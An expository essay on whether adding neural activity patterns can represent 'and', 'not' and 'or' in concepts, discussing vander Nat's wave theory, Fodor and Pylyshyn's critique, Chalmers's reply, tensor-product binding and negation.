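# Conjunction, negation and disjunction in superposed patterns of neural activity

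## Concepts as patterns of activity

Psychologists and philosophers of mind use "concept" to mean whatever lets a person sort things into a kind. Someone who has the concept "food" can recognise food, recall instances of it and think about it when there is none around. One widely held view of how brains do this is that each concept corresponds to a characteristic pattern of activity across a group of neurons. This view doesn't specify how brains represent complex concepts, such as "expensive food", which have other concepts as parts. One simple proposal is that the pattern for "expensive food" is the sum of the patterns for "expensive" and "food". In *Neurons, Concepts, and Connections in Thinking*, the philosopher Arnold vander Nat (2000) develops a version of this proposal in which the patterns are waves, and concludes that nobody can think "food or expensive" as a single concept.

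### Units, vectors and codes

The arithmetic comes from connectionism, the study of cognition using artificial neural networks. These networks consist of simple units. Each unit has a level of activation at any moment, often a number between 0 and 1, and influences other units through connections of differing strength, or weight. A unit is a drastically simplified neuron, but Russin, Williams and colleagues (2024) note in *From Frege to ChatGPT* that units and neurons both add up their weighted inputs and respond according to the total.

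A group of units' activation pattern is a vector, a list of the units' activation levels in a fixed order. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* explains how to read such patterns as points in space. Two units with activations 0.2 and 0.7 give a point in a plane, three units give a point in a cube, and larger groups give points in spaces we can calculate with but not draw. Similar patterns lie close together. In networks of the kind that Jeffrey Elman trained to predict the next word of a sentence, the patterns for "boy" and "cat" tend to lie nearer to each other than to those for "ball" or "potato", and the nouns as a group lie apart from the verbs.

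*Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) contrasts two ways of mapping concepts onto units. In a local representation, each entity has its own unit. In a distributed representation, each entity is a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit helps represent many entities. The same network can be local at one level and distributed at another. If single units stand for "has hooves", "swims" and "has fangs", the code is local for these characteristics but distributed for horses and dogs, because each animal corresponds to a pattern of characteristics. For the brain, vander Nat favors the distributed view and does not expect to find a single neuron for "grandmother" whose death would destroy the concept.

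A toy example with four units is enough for most of what follows. Let the pattern for "food" be f = (1,1,0,0) and the pattern for "expensive" be e = (0,0,1,1). Thinking of food activates the first two units, and thinking of something expensive activates the last two. This code only half meets the strict definition of a distributed code, because each concept uses several units but no unit is used by both concepts. The lack of overlap makes every sum easy to follow by eye.

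### Adding patterns and reading them back

To add two patterns, add them unit by unit. The sum of "food" and "expensive" is

f + e = (1,1,0,0) + (0,0,1,1) = (1,1,1,1).

All four units are now active, and nothing in the list (1,1,1,1) marks which activity came from which concept. The information is still there for anyone who knows what f and e look like, and the tool for extracting it is the dot product. To take the dot product of two patterns, multiply them unit by unit and add up the results:

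x · y = x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + … + xₙyₙ.

The dot product of f with itself is 1 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 2, which serves as the standard for "food fully present". The dot product of f with e is 0, so neither pattern contains any of the other; mathematicians call such patterns orthogonal. A pattern that shares one active unit with f, such as (1,0,1,0), gives 1, halfway up the scale. Now take the sum:

(f + e) · f = 1 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 2

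(f + e) · e = 0 + 0 + 1 + 1 = 2.

Each component gives exactly the value it would give alone, because the dot product distributes over addition: (f + e) · f equals f · f + e · f, and the second term is zero. If the patterns overlapped, that term would not be zero, and the reading for "food" would include a contribution from "expensive". The reading also depends on how strong the activity is. Doubling every activation in f doubles its reading to 4 without making it any more a pattern for food, so a reading can be interpreted only by comparison with a standard.

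In a neural network, a unit's net input is the dot product of the incoming activation pattern and the unit's list of weights, that is, the sum of the activations, each multiplied by the weight of its connection. A later unit with weights (1,1,0,0) on its four inputs therefore measures how much of f is present. This is the simplest form of read-out, in which one further unit extracts one piece of information from a pattern. The transformer, the architecture behind current language models, uses the dot product to route information. As Russin and colleagues explain, it passes information from one word position to another according to how well two vectors match, as measured by their dot product.

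Hinton and colleagues grant that orthogonal patterns prevent all interference between stored items, but a network needs overlap to generalise. Suppose a network learns that chimpanzees like onions by changing the connections that lead out of the active units. If the pattern for gorillas shares many of those units, the network will now tend to infer that gorillas like onions too, without having learned anything about gorillas. With orthogonal patterns, learning about chimpanzees would not affect what the network infers about gorillas. A realistic code is therefore likely to have overlaps, and the clean reading of 2 and 2 is a best case.

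### Two meanings of "superposition"

Adding patterns is called superposition in the older literature. Vander Nat also uses the word, taking it from physics, where waves that meet add together and the combined wave keeps the characteristics of its components.

More recent work on artificial networks uses "superposition" in a different sense. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) studies networks that store more features than they have units. A feature is a property that the network represents, usually as a direction in the space of its activations. Four units have room for at most four mutually orthogonal directions, so a network that stores five features in four units must let some directions overlap. They overlap even when only one feature is active. This is called feature superposition, and it describes how a network stores its features, whereas the sum of patterns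 describes what happens when two features are active together.

The two senses are easy to confuse because what older writers call superposition is close to what Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, calls composition. In his example of coloured shapes, a compositional code has one neuron for "green" and another for "square", and represents a green square by activating both. The sum f + e works in the same way. Another code assigns each coloured shape an arbitrary combination of four neurons, much as four bits can encode sixteen numbers. This code needs very few neurons, but no single neuron represents "green", and in general a weighted sum of the neurons' activities cannot pick out all the green shapes.

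Olah argues that the two strategies compete for the same representational space. With m on-off neurons, a network can represent either about m features that combine freely or a number of non-combining items that grows exponentially with m. It can mix the two strategies when only a few features are active at a time. The toy example has no feature superposition, since four units represent only two concepts.

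### "And", "not" and "or"

Logicians define the three connectives for propositions, which are whole statements that are true or false. "P and Q" is true when both parts are true, and "not P" is true exactly when P is false. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Logic*, "P or Q" is true if at least one of the joined statements is true, including when both are.

A concept is neither true nor false. It applies to some things and not to others, so the definitions need restating:

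- The conjunction "expensive food" applies to whatever is both food and expensive.
- The negation "not expensive" applies to everything that is not expensive. It covers more than "cheap" does, since a Tuesday is not expensive and not cheap either.
- The disjunction "food or expensive" applies to whatever falls under at least one of the two concepts.

Four things are enough to show every case.

| | food | expensive | expensive food | food or expensive | not food and not expensive |
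|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a loaf of bread | yes | no | no | yes | no |
| a white truffle | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| a Rolls-Royce | no | yes | no | yes | no |
| a pebble | no | no | no | no | yes |

The distinction between disjunctive concepts and disjunctive propositions makes little difference when a thought is about a single object, because "this is food-or-expensive" and "this is food, or this is expensive" are true of the same objects. It makes a difference when a thought is about many objects. If a shop sells only bread and diamond rings, everything in it is food-or-expensive. But "everything in it is food, or everything in it is expensive" is false, because the rings are not food and the bread is not expensive. A thinker who could join only whole propositions with "or" would need another way to grasp what is true of the shop. The distinction matters for vander Nat's position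 because he denies disjunctive concepts but accepts disjunctive propositions such as "it is expensive, or it is fashionable".

The last two columns of the table are exact opposites: wherever one has "yes", the other has "no". This is an instance of a law named after the nineteenth-century logician Augustus De Morgan. To deny "A or B" is to assert "not-A and not-B". Negate both sides, cancel the double negation on the left, and the law becomes a recipe for disjunction:

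A or B = not (not-A and not-B).

The recipe holds for concepts as well as propositions, because taking the complement of a set is analogous to negation and forming the union of two sets is analogous to "or", as LOUIS's open textbook points out in *Chapter 7 Logic*. The recipe depends on classical logic, because cancelling a double negation amounts to assuming that every statement is either true or false. *De Morgan laws*, an entry in the mathematics wiki nLab, treats that step separately because constructive mathematicians do not take it for granted.

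The recipe applies "not" three times, twice to simple concepts and once to a conjunction. Building disjunction out of patterns in this way therefore requires a "not" operation that works on sums of patterns as well as on the patterns of simple concepts.

### Wholes, parts and arrangement

The principle of compositionality is the usual reason for expecting the pattern for a complex concept to depend on the patterns of its parts. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004) formulates it, the meanings of the constituents and the way they are combined determine the meaning of the whole. The principle would explain why people understand sentences they have never encountered before, because they know the words and how to combine them.

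Russin and colleagues distinguish two readings of the principle of compositionality. It can be a claim about meanings that leaves open how people work them out, or a psychological hypothesis that people assemble the meaning of the whole from the parts. They illustrate the difference with a toy language from the philosopher Gareth Evans, which has ten names and ten predicates, making a hundred possible sentences. One speaker might know the twenty words and a rule for joining them, while another might have memorized all hundred sentences. Nobody could tell the two apart from those sentences alone. But if both hear a new name with one predicate, only the first speaker will understand it with the other nine. The proposal that brains add patterns belongs to the psychological reading, and it passes this test easily because once a new concept has a pattern, that pattern can be added to any other.

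Addition captures the mode of combination less well, because the order of the terms makes no difference, since f + e and e + f are the same list of numbers. This doesn't matter for "expensive food", because whatever is expensive and food is also food and expensive. But "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" have the same parts and different meanings, and if each thought were only the sum of its three patterns, the two thoughts would have the same pattern. Hinton and colleagues describe one solution, which is to give each role its own group of units. In the thought that chimpanzees like onions, the pattern for chimpanzees then occupies the group for the one who likes, and the pattern for onions occupies the group for what is liked. The division into groups preserves the arrangement, which addition alone would lose.

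In 1943, Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts showed how to wire simple threshold units into networks that perform logical operations, including "or". For example, two input units, each standing for a statement, can feed one output unit. If the output unit needs both inputs to reach its threshold, it is active only when both statements are true. If the threshold is low enough for one input to suffice, the same unit computes "or". This requires an output unit in addition to the two inputs, with its threshold set appropriately, and the sum f + e contains no such unit. Researchers who study trained models are also still asking how networks combine the vectors they use, and *Relational Composition* (2024) urges them to look for clues in the many existing ideas about compositional representation. The simplest of those ideas is that combining concepts means adding their patterns, as in the toy example.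 The question is then which of the logical combinations "and", "not" and "or" addition can produce.

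## Conjunction by adding patterns

Addition suits conjunction better than it suits negation or disjunction, because the sum f + e contains the patterns of both components. Vander Nat bases his theory of complex concepts on this match between addition and conjunction. He posted his manuscript on a university website and revised it between 2000 and 2009. He calls the manuscript's physiology speculative and admits that it lacks the empirical support a scientific hypothesis needs. The "Experimental Results" section contains only a notice that it is not available.

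### Nodes, waves and relays

The basic component of the theory is the node, a group of neurons whose connections make it behave as a unit. The neurons may be scattered over the brain. Nodes are permanent, but a thought lasts only while its nodes are active. Vander Nat supposes that each node has a characteristic wave pattern, which depends on how its neurons are arranged and how fast they fire. When the node for "elephant" becomes active, this wave spreads, and on his view the wave itself is the thought of an elephant.

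One node can activate another through synapses or through resonance. Synaptic activation, the more familiar way, happens when the incoming impulses exceed the receiving node's threshold. In resonance, a wave activates any node built to vibrate in the same pattern, as a sounding tuning fork sets off a second fork of the same pitch.

Characteristic patterns also distinguish vander Nat's theory from standard connectionism as he understands it. In a connectionist network, he writes, a node has no pattern of its own, and "activation pattern" refers to how much input each node has accumulated at a given moment. The vectors of the toy example can still represent his waves if each number gives the strength of one frequency. Adding waves is then the same as adding vectors, provided that components of the same frequency are in step, since two equal waves that are exactly out of step cancel.

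In this theory, a concept is a relay node, a group of neurons that has no content of its own and passes activation between other nodes. The relay node for "hot" is attached to a stored sensation of heat, which serves as its definition. It is also attached to whatever has turned out to fit that definition, such as the concepts "flames" and "furnace", memories of hot things, and the word "hot".

A complex concept also needs an operator node. In vander Nat's main example, the nodes for "edible" and "nourishing" have permanent connections to a conjunctive operator, which leads to a relay node. The relay node, which is the concept "food", becomes active if and only if "edible" and "nourishing" are active at the same time. Other operators stand for "not" and "can", so "bachelor" is represented as adult, male and not married, and "unbendable" as not able to be bent. Vander Nat then supposes that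 the activation pattern of a complex concept is the sum a + b + c + … of the patterns of its parts.

This design contains conjunction twice, once in the operator node and once in the sum of the patterns for "edible" and "nourishing". The operator node works like a McCulloch–Pitts threshold unit that fires only when both of its inputs are active. A brain could have this operator without the sum, because the relay node for "food" could have an arbitrary pattern that shared nothing with "edible" or "nourishing". "Food" would then cause a person to think "edible", whereas the sum is supposed to make "edible" part of thinking "food".

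Adding patterns can also represent combinations that nobody has stored. According to Vander Nat, a person who has the concepts "yellow" and "telephone" does not automatically have the concept "yellow telephone". Concepts form only when experience builds lasting connections, and few people have had much experience with yellow telephones. But anyone who hears the phrase links the two concepts for a moment, and the resulting thought is the sum of their patterns. A finite number of neurons can therefore support an open-ended range of thoughts. By contrast, most people know things about "expensive food" that they could not work out from what they know about food and about expensive things. This extra knowledge must come from the relay node's connections, because the sum contains only what "expensive" and "food" contribute.

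### When a decoder can recover the parts

The theory depends on the superposition principle, the claim from physics that addition preserves the parts. According to vander Nat, the single wave that constitutes the thought "Rembrandt painted the Night Watch" contains three waves that could be isolated from it. He compares this to listening to an orchestra. The instruments produce one complex sound wave at the eardrum, but a listener hears the individual instruments because the brain "somehow" decomposes the wave.

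The physics guarantees less than this. Waves in a linear medium do add, and they pass through each other unchanged. It does not follow that only one set of components could have produced a given total. Suppose that the four units of the toy example also carry the concepts "fragile", g = (1,0,1,0), and "toy", h = (0,1,0,1). Then

g + h = (1,0,1,0) + (0,1,0,1) = (1,1,1,1) = f + e.

"Fragile toy" and "expensive food" have the same pattern. The dot product can't distinguish them either, since testing "expensive food" for "fragile" gives (f + e) · g = 1 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 2, the same value as when "fragile" is fully present.

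The same ambiguity arises if the patterns are waves instead of lists. If the four units are frequencies of 10, 20, 30 and 40 hertz, Fourier analysis, which splits a wave into its frequencies, will find all four at equal strength. It cannot show whether the 10-hertz component was paired with the 20-hertz one, as part of "food", or with the 30-hertz one, as part of "fragile". Giving every concept its own frequency would remove the ambiguity, but this would be a local code, with one frequency per concept instead of one neuron.

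Vander Nat's account of judgment has the same problem. He proposes that people judge "Chicago is a city" to be true because the pattern for "Chicago" already includes the pattern for "city", along with those for "in Illinois" and "on the edge of Lake Michigan". Adding the pattern for "city" then strengthens part of the pattern for "Chicago", and the increased resonance registers as agreement. In the toy code, the same test would lead a person to accept that expensive food is fragile, since the pattern for "fragile", (1,0,1,0), is as much a part of the pattern for "expensive food", (1,1,1,1), as (1,1,0,0) is.

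A decoder can recover the parts if it knows which patterns are possible and these are suitably restricted. One sufficient restriction is linear independence, which means that no pattern is a weighted sum of the others. Every total then corresponds to exactly one set of weights. The patterns f, e, g and h are not independent, because h = f + e − g. There can be no more independent patterns than units, so four units allow at most four.

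The alternative is to limit how many concepts can be active together. There are six patterns in which exactly two of the four units are active, and fifteen ways of choosing two of these patterns. Twelve of these pairs have a unique sum. For instance, only (1,1,0,0) and (1,0,1,0) add up to (2,1,1,0). The other three pairs all add up to (1,1,1,1). So a decoder designed for these six patterns, with exactly two present, can usually identify the pair. A single dot product is not enough, however. The dot product of (2,1,1,0) with (0,1,1,0) is 2, so a simple read-out unit would indicate that the concept (0,1,1,0) was fully present when it was not in the sum.

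Such limits are a problem for vander Nat's theory, in which thoughts have many components. The pattern for "city" is already a sum of the patterns for "place", "large group of people live there", "has streets", "has houses" and "has businesses". The pattern for "Chicago" includes all of these and more, and it grows as the thinker recalls further facts. Each added component creates more ways to reach the same total. A brain has far more than four units, and exact coincidences become rare when there are many units and little overlap. But decoding still requires a list of the possible patterns, which the superposition principle does not provide.

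The principle also holds only for linear systems, in which the response to two inputs together equals the sum of the responses to each. Units with thresholds or ceilings are not linear. If no unit's activation can exceed 1, then (2,1,1,0), (1,2,1,0) and (1,1,2,0), which are the sums of three different pairs, all become (1,1,1,0). Each possible total then belongs to three different pairs, so a decoder cannot identify any of the fifteen pairs. Vander Nat's nodes have activation thresholds, so he needs a reason to think that the waves add linearly even though the nodes that produce and receive them do not respond linearly.

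### What makes a sum a conjunction

Even when a decoder can recover both "food" and "expensive" from a pattern, the thinker may not be thinking of expensive food. In an example from Vander Nat himself, somebody says the word "cat" very loudly. The hearer thinks "cat" and "very loud", but not "very loud cat", because no causal link joins the two thoughts. Yet both waves are present at once, so they add. Their sum is the same whether or not the hearer combines the concepts, so something else must determine whether the hearer does.

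An experiment that tests additivity by recording brain activity might find that the pattern for "expensive food" equals the sum of the patterns for "expensive" and "food". A person who merely kept both words in mind would produce the same result, so the experiment needs a comparison with the two words as an uncombined list. It also needs a rival hypothesis, such as that the brain multiplies patterns unit by unit, which leaves only the activity that both concepts share. For the overlapping patterns (1,1,0,0) and (0,1,1,0), multiplying gives (0,1,0,0) and adding gives (1,2,1,0). For the orthogonal patterns f and e, multiplying gives no activity.

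Logic also requires that people be able to use a conjunction without accepting it. Someone who thinks "this is not expensive food" rejects the conjunction and leaves open whether the thing is food. Someone who thinks "if this is expensive food, the critics will like it" accepts neither part. If having both patterns active meant accepting that the thing is food and that it is expensive, nobody could think either thought. And if a thought were only the sum of its active patterns, "if this is food, it is expensive" would have the same pattern as "this is expensive food".

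Vander Nat addresses the first difficulty by separating thinking from judging. A person can think that Chicago is an elephant and then judge the thought to be false. In his theory, every proposition has its own node, which records whether the proposition was evaluated as true, false or null. Null means that the thinker's information does not settle the matter. Further operators use these values to compute the values of compound propositions. "P and Q" receives the lower of the two values, and "If P then Q" receives the higher of Q's value and the inverse of P's. A thinker can therefore entertain a conjunction, deny it or reason from it as a supposition. However, the operators perform the logic, while the patterns of the simple predications only supply the initial values, by agreeing or disagreeing with what the thinker has already stored.

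### Fodor and Pylyshyn on parts and wholes

Fodor and Pylyshyn made a more general objection to theories of this family in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). They argue that representations in connectionist networks have causal relations to each other but lack the part-whole relations that thought requires.

They ask the reader to compare two machines that both infer A from "A and B". The first is a network in which a node labelled "A&B" is connected to nodes labelled "A" and "B", so that activity in the first node activates the other two. The second machine writes expressions on a tape and follows the rule that it writes P wherever an expression of the form P&Q appears. On the tape, the expression "A" is part of the expression "A&B", and the one rule covers every conjunction, however complicated the conjuncts are. In the network, only the label contains an "A". The node has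 no meaningful parts, and the network would behave the same way if its designer swapped the labels.

According to Fodor and Pylyshyn, a network can therefore have arbitrary gaps in what it infers. An engineer could build one that infers "John went to the store" from a conjunction about two people or four people, but not three, and no human reasons like that. Fodor and Pylyshyn make a similar point about phrases. Something is a brown cow if and only if it is brown and it is a cow, and the same pattern holds for "red square" and a very large range of other phrases. They explain this by saying that "brown" is a constituent of "brown cow" and means the same inside the phrase as outside it.

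Fodor and Pylyshyn's criticism applies to a relay node on its own. The relay for "food" has connections to "edible" and "nourishing", but no part of it means "edible". By contrast, the pattern f makes the same contribution to every sum it enters. If the patterns are orthogonal, a read-out unit for f gives 2 whether the sum contains one other pattern or ten, so the unit that recovers "A" from "A and B" also recovers it from "A and B and C". As long as the parts can be recovered, addition has no gaps of the kind that Fodor and Pylyshyn describe.

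It is less clear whether f is a genuine constituent of f + e. Fodor and Pylyshyn warn against confusing constituents with mere physical parts, since a pattern spread over a thousand neurons has a thousand parts, none of which need mean anything. They also consider a proposal much closer to addition, on which a complex thought is a set of features and its constituents are subsets of that set. They object that too many subsets qualify. If "John loves Mary" is the set {John as subject, loves, Mary as object}, then {John as subject, Mary as object} is a subset, but it corresponds to no constituent of the sentence. The spurious "fragile" in the pattern for "expensive food" is an example of the same problem, with units in place of features.

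Addition is also less suited to phrases in which the adjective's contribution depends on the noun. A good book is good to read, while a good rest leaves one refreshed. Fodor and Pylyshyn conclude that "good" has a constant meaning with a gap that the noun fills, roughly "answers to the relevant interest in things of this kind". "Expensive" arguably works the same way, because an expensive loaf costs much less than a cheap car. If e is the same list of numbers in "expensive food" and "expensive car", addition cannot adjust the standard of price to the noun. A later stage of processing could do so after reading out both components, but it would need information about which standard belongs to which noun. Addition suits concepts like "brown" to the extent that their contribution does not depend on what they are combined with.

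### Chalmers's reply

Chalmers (1993), in *Connectionism and compositionality*, objects that Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument against networks proves too much. Everyone in the debate, including Fodor and Pylyshyn, accepts that a network can implement a Turing machine, the idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Such a network can certainly handle meanings built out of parts, but nothing in the argument exempts it. If the argument were sound, it would show that these networks are impossible too, along with any brain that resembles a network.

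Chalmers thinks Fodor and Pylyshyn go wrong when they move from local to distributed representations. They develop their case with one node per concept, then say that nothing relevant changes if each node is really a pattern over a cluster of units. If every concept is tied to fixed units, a network can combine concepts only by switching on all the relevant units. This produces what Chalmers calls an "unstructured sum", which is the same for "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John". With distributed representations, a concept need not be tied to fixed units. It can occupy different units on different occasions, or produce different patterns on the same units, depending on its neighbours and its position in the whole.

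Chalmers supports this with an experiment on a recursive auto-associative memory, a type of network designed by Jordan Pollack that learns to compress structured sentences into patterns of fixed length. He used five possible fillers each for the subject, verb and object, which made 125 active sentences such as "John loves Michael" and 125 passive ones such as "Michael is loved by John". Each word had a 13-unit code. The network compressed three codes at a time, 39 units in all, into 13 units, and learned to reconstruct the original 39 from those 13. When a sentence contained a phrase, the network's 13-unit code for the phrase served as one of the three inputs. After training, the network could decode all 250 sentences.

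A second network then learned to turn the 13-unit code for an active sentence into the code for its passive counterpart without unpacking the sentence into its words. Chalmers trained it on 75 pairs and tested it on the 50 active sentences he had held back. All 50 outputs decoded to the correct passive sentence, and the conversion from passive to active was just as accurate.

The experiment is a reply to Fodor and Brian McLaughlin's 1990 claim that an operation can be sensitive to structure only if the representation of the whole contains explicit tokens of its parts. The philosopher Tim van Gelder had already denied this on general grounds. According to Chalmers, van Gelder held that putting the representations of the parts side by side is one way to represent a whole, but that meanings built out of parts do not require it. The experiment is small, with one sentence frame and 60 per cent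 of the possible pairs in the training set. Chalmers does not offer it as a model of human learning, since people can form passives without first hearing more than half of all possible sentences. One success is enough for an existence proof, and the network's perfect score on new sentences makes it unlikely that it had merely memorised pairs.

Fodor and McLaughlin also object that the architecture does not explain why human minds that can represent "a loves b" can also represent "b loves a", and the experiment cannot answer this objection. They grant that an engineer can wire a network so that it represents one if and only if it represents the other, but the engineer could just as easily link "a loves b" to some unrelated thought instead. Chalmers points out that a brain with different wiring might also lose the ability to represent both. He says the question is whether the right kind of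 network would develop under any normal conditions, and concedes that connectionists had no account of development that could settle it.

These replies defend networks but do little to support plain addition. The memory network adds up its inputs, but the connections from each of the three positions have their own weights, so "John" contributes one pattern from the first position and another from the third. The units then pass the totals through a nonlinear function. Vander Nat's nodes are anchored in Chalmers's sense, since each has one natural pattern of its own. Unless something else marks how the parts fit together, his sums are unstructured.

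### Which property belongs to which object

The cost of an unstructured sum shows up as soon as there are two objects to think about. Imagine a red triangle next to a blue square, and give "red", "blue", "triangle" and "square" one unit each, in that order. The pattern for the scene is

red triangle + blue square = (1,0,1,0) + (0,1,0,1) = (1,1,1,1).

Now swap the colours:

blue triangle + red square = (0,1,1,0) + (1,0,0,1) = (1,1,1,1).

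The four concepts are independent here, so a decoder can recover all of them without error, but it can't recover which colour goes with which shape. This is the binding problem. Restricting which patterns are allowed will not solve it, because the same four concepts are present in both scenes.

Vander Nat raises the problem himself, with an apple that has a leaf on its stem. It is not enough, he says, for "red", "apple-shaped", "green" and "leaf-shaped" to be active together, because "red" has to go with the apple and "green" with the leaf. His solution is a supply of pointer nodes. When a person attends to the apple, a pointer node forms a temporary link to that part of the visual field and to the features detected there. The pointer can stay active after the person looks away, which allows further thoughts about the same apple. Each pointer has a pattern unlike any other pattern active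 at the time, and this reference value, δ, modifies the pattern of every concept linked to the pointer. The two scenes then have different sums:

red triangle, blue square: δ₁×red + δ₁×triangle + δ₂×blue + δ₂×square

blue triangle, red square: δ₁×blue + δ₁×triangle + δ₂×red + δ₂×square.

The modification distributes over addition, so δ×(a + b) equals δ×a + δ×b, and marking a complex concept marks each of its parts. Multiplying waves, the principle behind AM radio, is one physical operation with this property. Multiplying a 40-hertz wave by a 3-hertz wave produces components at 37 and 43 hertz, and multiplying it by a 5-hertz wave produces components at 35 and 45. Suppose "red" is 40 hertz, "triangle" 60, "blue" 80 and "square" 100, and the pointers are 3 hertz for the triangle and its color and 5 hertz for the square and its color. The red triangle and blue square then give components at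 37, 43, 57, 63, 75, 85, 95 and 105 hertz. Swapping the colors now changes the total, because the blue triangle and red square give components at 35, 45, 57, 63, 77, 83, 95 and 105 hertz.

On this reading, the repair interferes with recognition, because a marked "red" has no component left at 40 hertz and a node tuned to 40 hertz would no longer resonate with it. Either every node must respond to all the marked versions of its pattern, or something must remove the marker first. Vander Nat needs resonance to recognise features and to judge truth, so he needs a version of × that keeps concepts recognisable and objects distinct.

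Reference values also do not specify roles. The sum δ₁×John + loves + δ₂×Mary marks John and Mary as different individuals but does not indicate who loves whom. Vander Nat gives relational concepts argument places, so that "violinist" is formed by attaching "violin" to one argument of "plays". The structure is again in the connections, and the patterns are added afterwards.

Fodor and Pylyshyn show how hard it is to represent roles by adding more features. Separate features for "John as agent" and "Mary as patient" distinguish "John loves Mary" from "Mary loves John", but such features fail with longer thoughts. Suppose one person believes that John loves Mary while Bill hates Sally, and another believes that it is Sally whom John loves and Mary whom Bill hates. Both beliefs have the same features: John as agent, Bill as agent, Mary as patient, Sally as patient, loving and hating. More specific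 features, such as "agent of a loving of Mary", would distinguish them, but the number needed would approach the number of sentences in the language. Fodor and Pylyshyn cite the psychologist George Miller's estimate that English has about as many well-formed twenty-word sentences as there have been seconds in the history of the universe.

### Tensor products

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky published a method that builds the combined patterns systematically, without reserving a unit for each combination in advance. It binds two patterns by multiplying every number in the first by every number in the second. The result is their tensor product, written with the sign ⊗. For example, if the colours are red = (1,1) and blue = (1,−1), and the shapes are triangle = (1,0) and square = (0,1), each product of a colour and a shape has four numbers. The first two are the colour's first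 number times each number of the shape, and the last two are the colour's second number times each number of the shape.

| | Pattern |
|---|---|
| red ⊗ triangle | (1, 0, 1, 0) |
| blue ⊗ square | (0, 1, 0, −1) |
| **red triangle and blue square (sum)** | **(1, 1, 1, −1)** |
| blue ⊗ triangle | (1, 0, −1, 0) |
| red ⊗ square | (0, 1, 0, 1) |
| **blue triangle and red square (sum)** | **(1, 1, −1, 1)** |

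The sums differ, and a simple read-out recovers the bindings. For the triangle in the first scene, splitting (1,1,1,−1) into the pairs (1,1) and (1,−1) and taking the dot product of each pair with (1,0) gives 1 and 1, the pattern for red. Using (0,1) for the square gives 1 and −1, the pattern for blue. The same steps give a blue triangle and a red square in the second scene. As Chalmers observes, a concept in Smolensky's system occupies entirely different units depending on what it is bound to, and this is how the system avoids the unstructured sum. Here, the colour of the triangle occupies the first and third units, and the colour of the square occupies the second and fourth.

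This scheme still uses addition to combine the bound pairs, so "red triangle and blue square" is a sum, as f + e was. But binding, which makes a single concept out of "red" and "triangle", now uses multiplication.

Tensor products require many units. Binding a pattern of 13 units to another of 13 takes 169 units, and binding the result to a third takes 2,197. Thoughts with several levels of structure require these further products. If John ⊗ agent, Mary ⊗ patient, Bill ⊗ agent and Sally ⊗ patient are all added together with the two verbs, the two beliefs in Fodor and Pylyshyn's example become indistinguishable again, and a third factor has to mark which agent belongs with which verb. The compressed codes in Chalmers's experiment stayed at 13 units however deep the nesting went, but unlike tensor products, they had to be learned by a network.

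A different difficulty concerns what remains constant when a concept changes roles. The dot product of two bound pairs equals the product of the dot products of their members:

(a ⊗ x) · (b ⊗ y) = (a · b)(x · y).

If the patterns for "agent" and "patient" are orthogonal, then x · y = 0, and John as agent has no similarity to John as patient. A unit with fixed weights that has learned to respond to John as agent will therefore not respond to John as patient. Fodor and Pylyshyn made the same complaint about role-specific features, that "John as agent" is no closer to "John as patient" than it is to "has a handle". Tensor products partly answer this complaint, because the same read-out procedure extracts John from either role once it receives the pattern for that role. But some part of the system has to do this extraction before the rest can treat John the same way in both roles.

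Overlapping roles would restore some of the similarity but make read-out less clean. If agent = (1,0) and patient = (0.6,0.8), their dot product is 0.6, so John as agent and John as patient have 60 per cent of the similarity that identical patterns would have. But decoding the agent from John ⊗ agent + Mary ⊗ patient then gives John + 0.6 × Mary.

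## Negation and the missing opposite pattern

Vander Nat's physical counterpart for conjunction is addition, because waves add up when they meet. He admits that he has no physical counterpart for negation. Nature does not seem to combine waves in any way that corresponds to "not", and he describes the negative patterns in his theory as "speculative formalities".

Negation has to change the pattern of the particular concept it applies to, and vander Nat introduces a factor F that does this. Giving "not" its own pattern, n, and adding it like any other would not work, because the sum does not show which concept is negated. "Food that is not expensive" and "something expensive that is not food" would both have the pattern n + f + e.

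### A factor defined by its effects

The factor F turns a pattern a into its opposite, F×a. Vander Nat suggests that F might involve a special frequency that the brain uses for nothing else, but he does not otherwise explain what F does to a wave. He requires only that F×a be unlike any other combination of patterns and that its consequences be the opposite of a's. In the thought "non-singing", F blocks or weakens the contribution of "singing", while the negative operator contributes its own information at full strength. Without the weakening, a node tuned to "singing" would also resonate with "non-singing".

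The consequences of F×a show up when a person judges whether a thought is true. The judgment depends on comparing the predicate's pattern with the subject's, which by then includes whatever the thinker perceives or recalls about the same object. The comparison has three possible outcomes:

- **Agreement.** Every part of the predicate's pattern is already in the subject's pattern, and the thought receives the value TRUE.
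- **Disagreement.** Some part of the predicate's pattern is the opposite of some part of the subject's, and the thought receives the value FALSE.
- **Indifference.** Neither of these holds, and the thought receives the value NULL.

"Chicago is an elephant" evaluates to FALSE because "elephant" includes "living" and "Chicago" includes "non-living", and one such clash is enough. "Abraham Lincoln was a stamp collector" evaluates to NULL for anyone who has never heard about his hobbies. If the predicate is negated, the procedure compares the subject with the predicate without its "not", then swaps TRUE and FALSE but leaves NULL unchanged.

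Vander Nat illustrates this with a person who is looking for a green box and sees a red one. He supposes that colour detectors exclude each other, so that when the detector for red responds to an object, the detector for green cannot. Because the person has green in mind, the brain tests the box for green anyway. The test fails, and the failure attaches F to "green". The pattern for the box is now

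δ×box + δ×red + δ×F×green,

where δ marks all three components as belonging to the same object. "Green" disagrees with F×green, so "it is green" is FALSE and "it is not green" is TRUE. The person thinks, "there's a box, but it's not green".

The negative component of this pattern comes from a failed test, which happened only because the person had a question in mind. Someone who wanted any box would have had δ×box + δ×red, which contains nothing about green. Negation in general seems to depend on a question in this way. Coopmans, Mai and Martin (2024), in *"Not" in the brain and behavior*, give the example of a child who holds a finger very close to a sibling's arm and protests, "I'm not touching them." Someone watching can see the finger and the arm but can't see the "not touching" itself.

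It is less clear how the brain would detect a disagreement. Vander Nat supposes that opposite waves produce a dissonance when they meet. But by his own superposition principle, "green" and F×green should add and each keep its character. If F×green is also unlike every other pattern, the brain needs a mechanism to recognise it as the opposite of "green" in particular.

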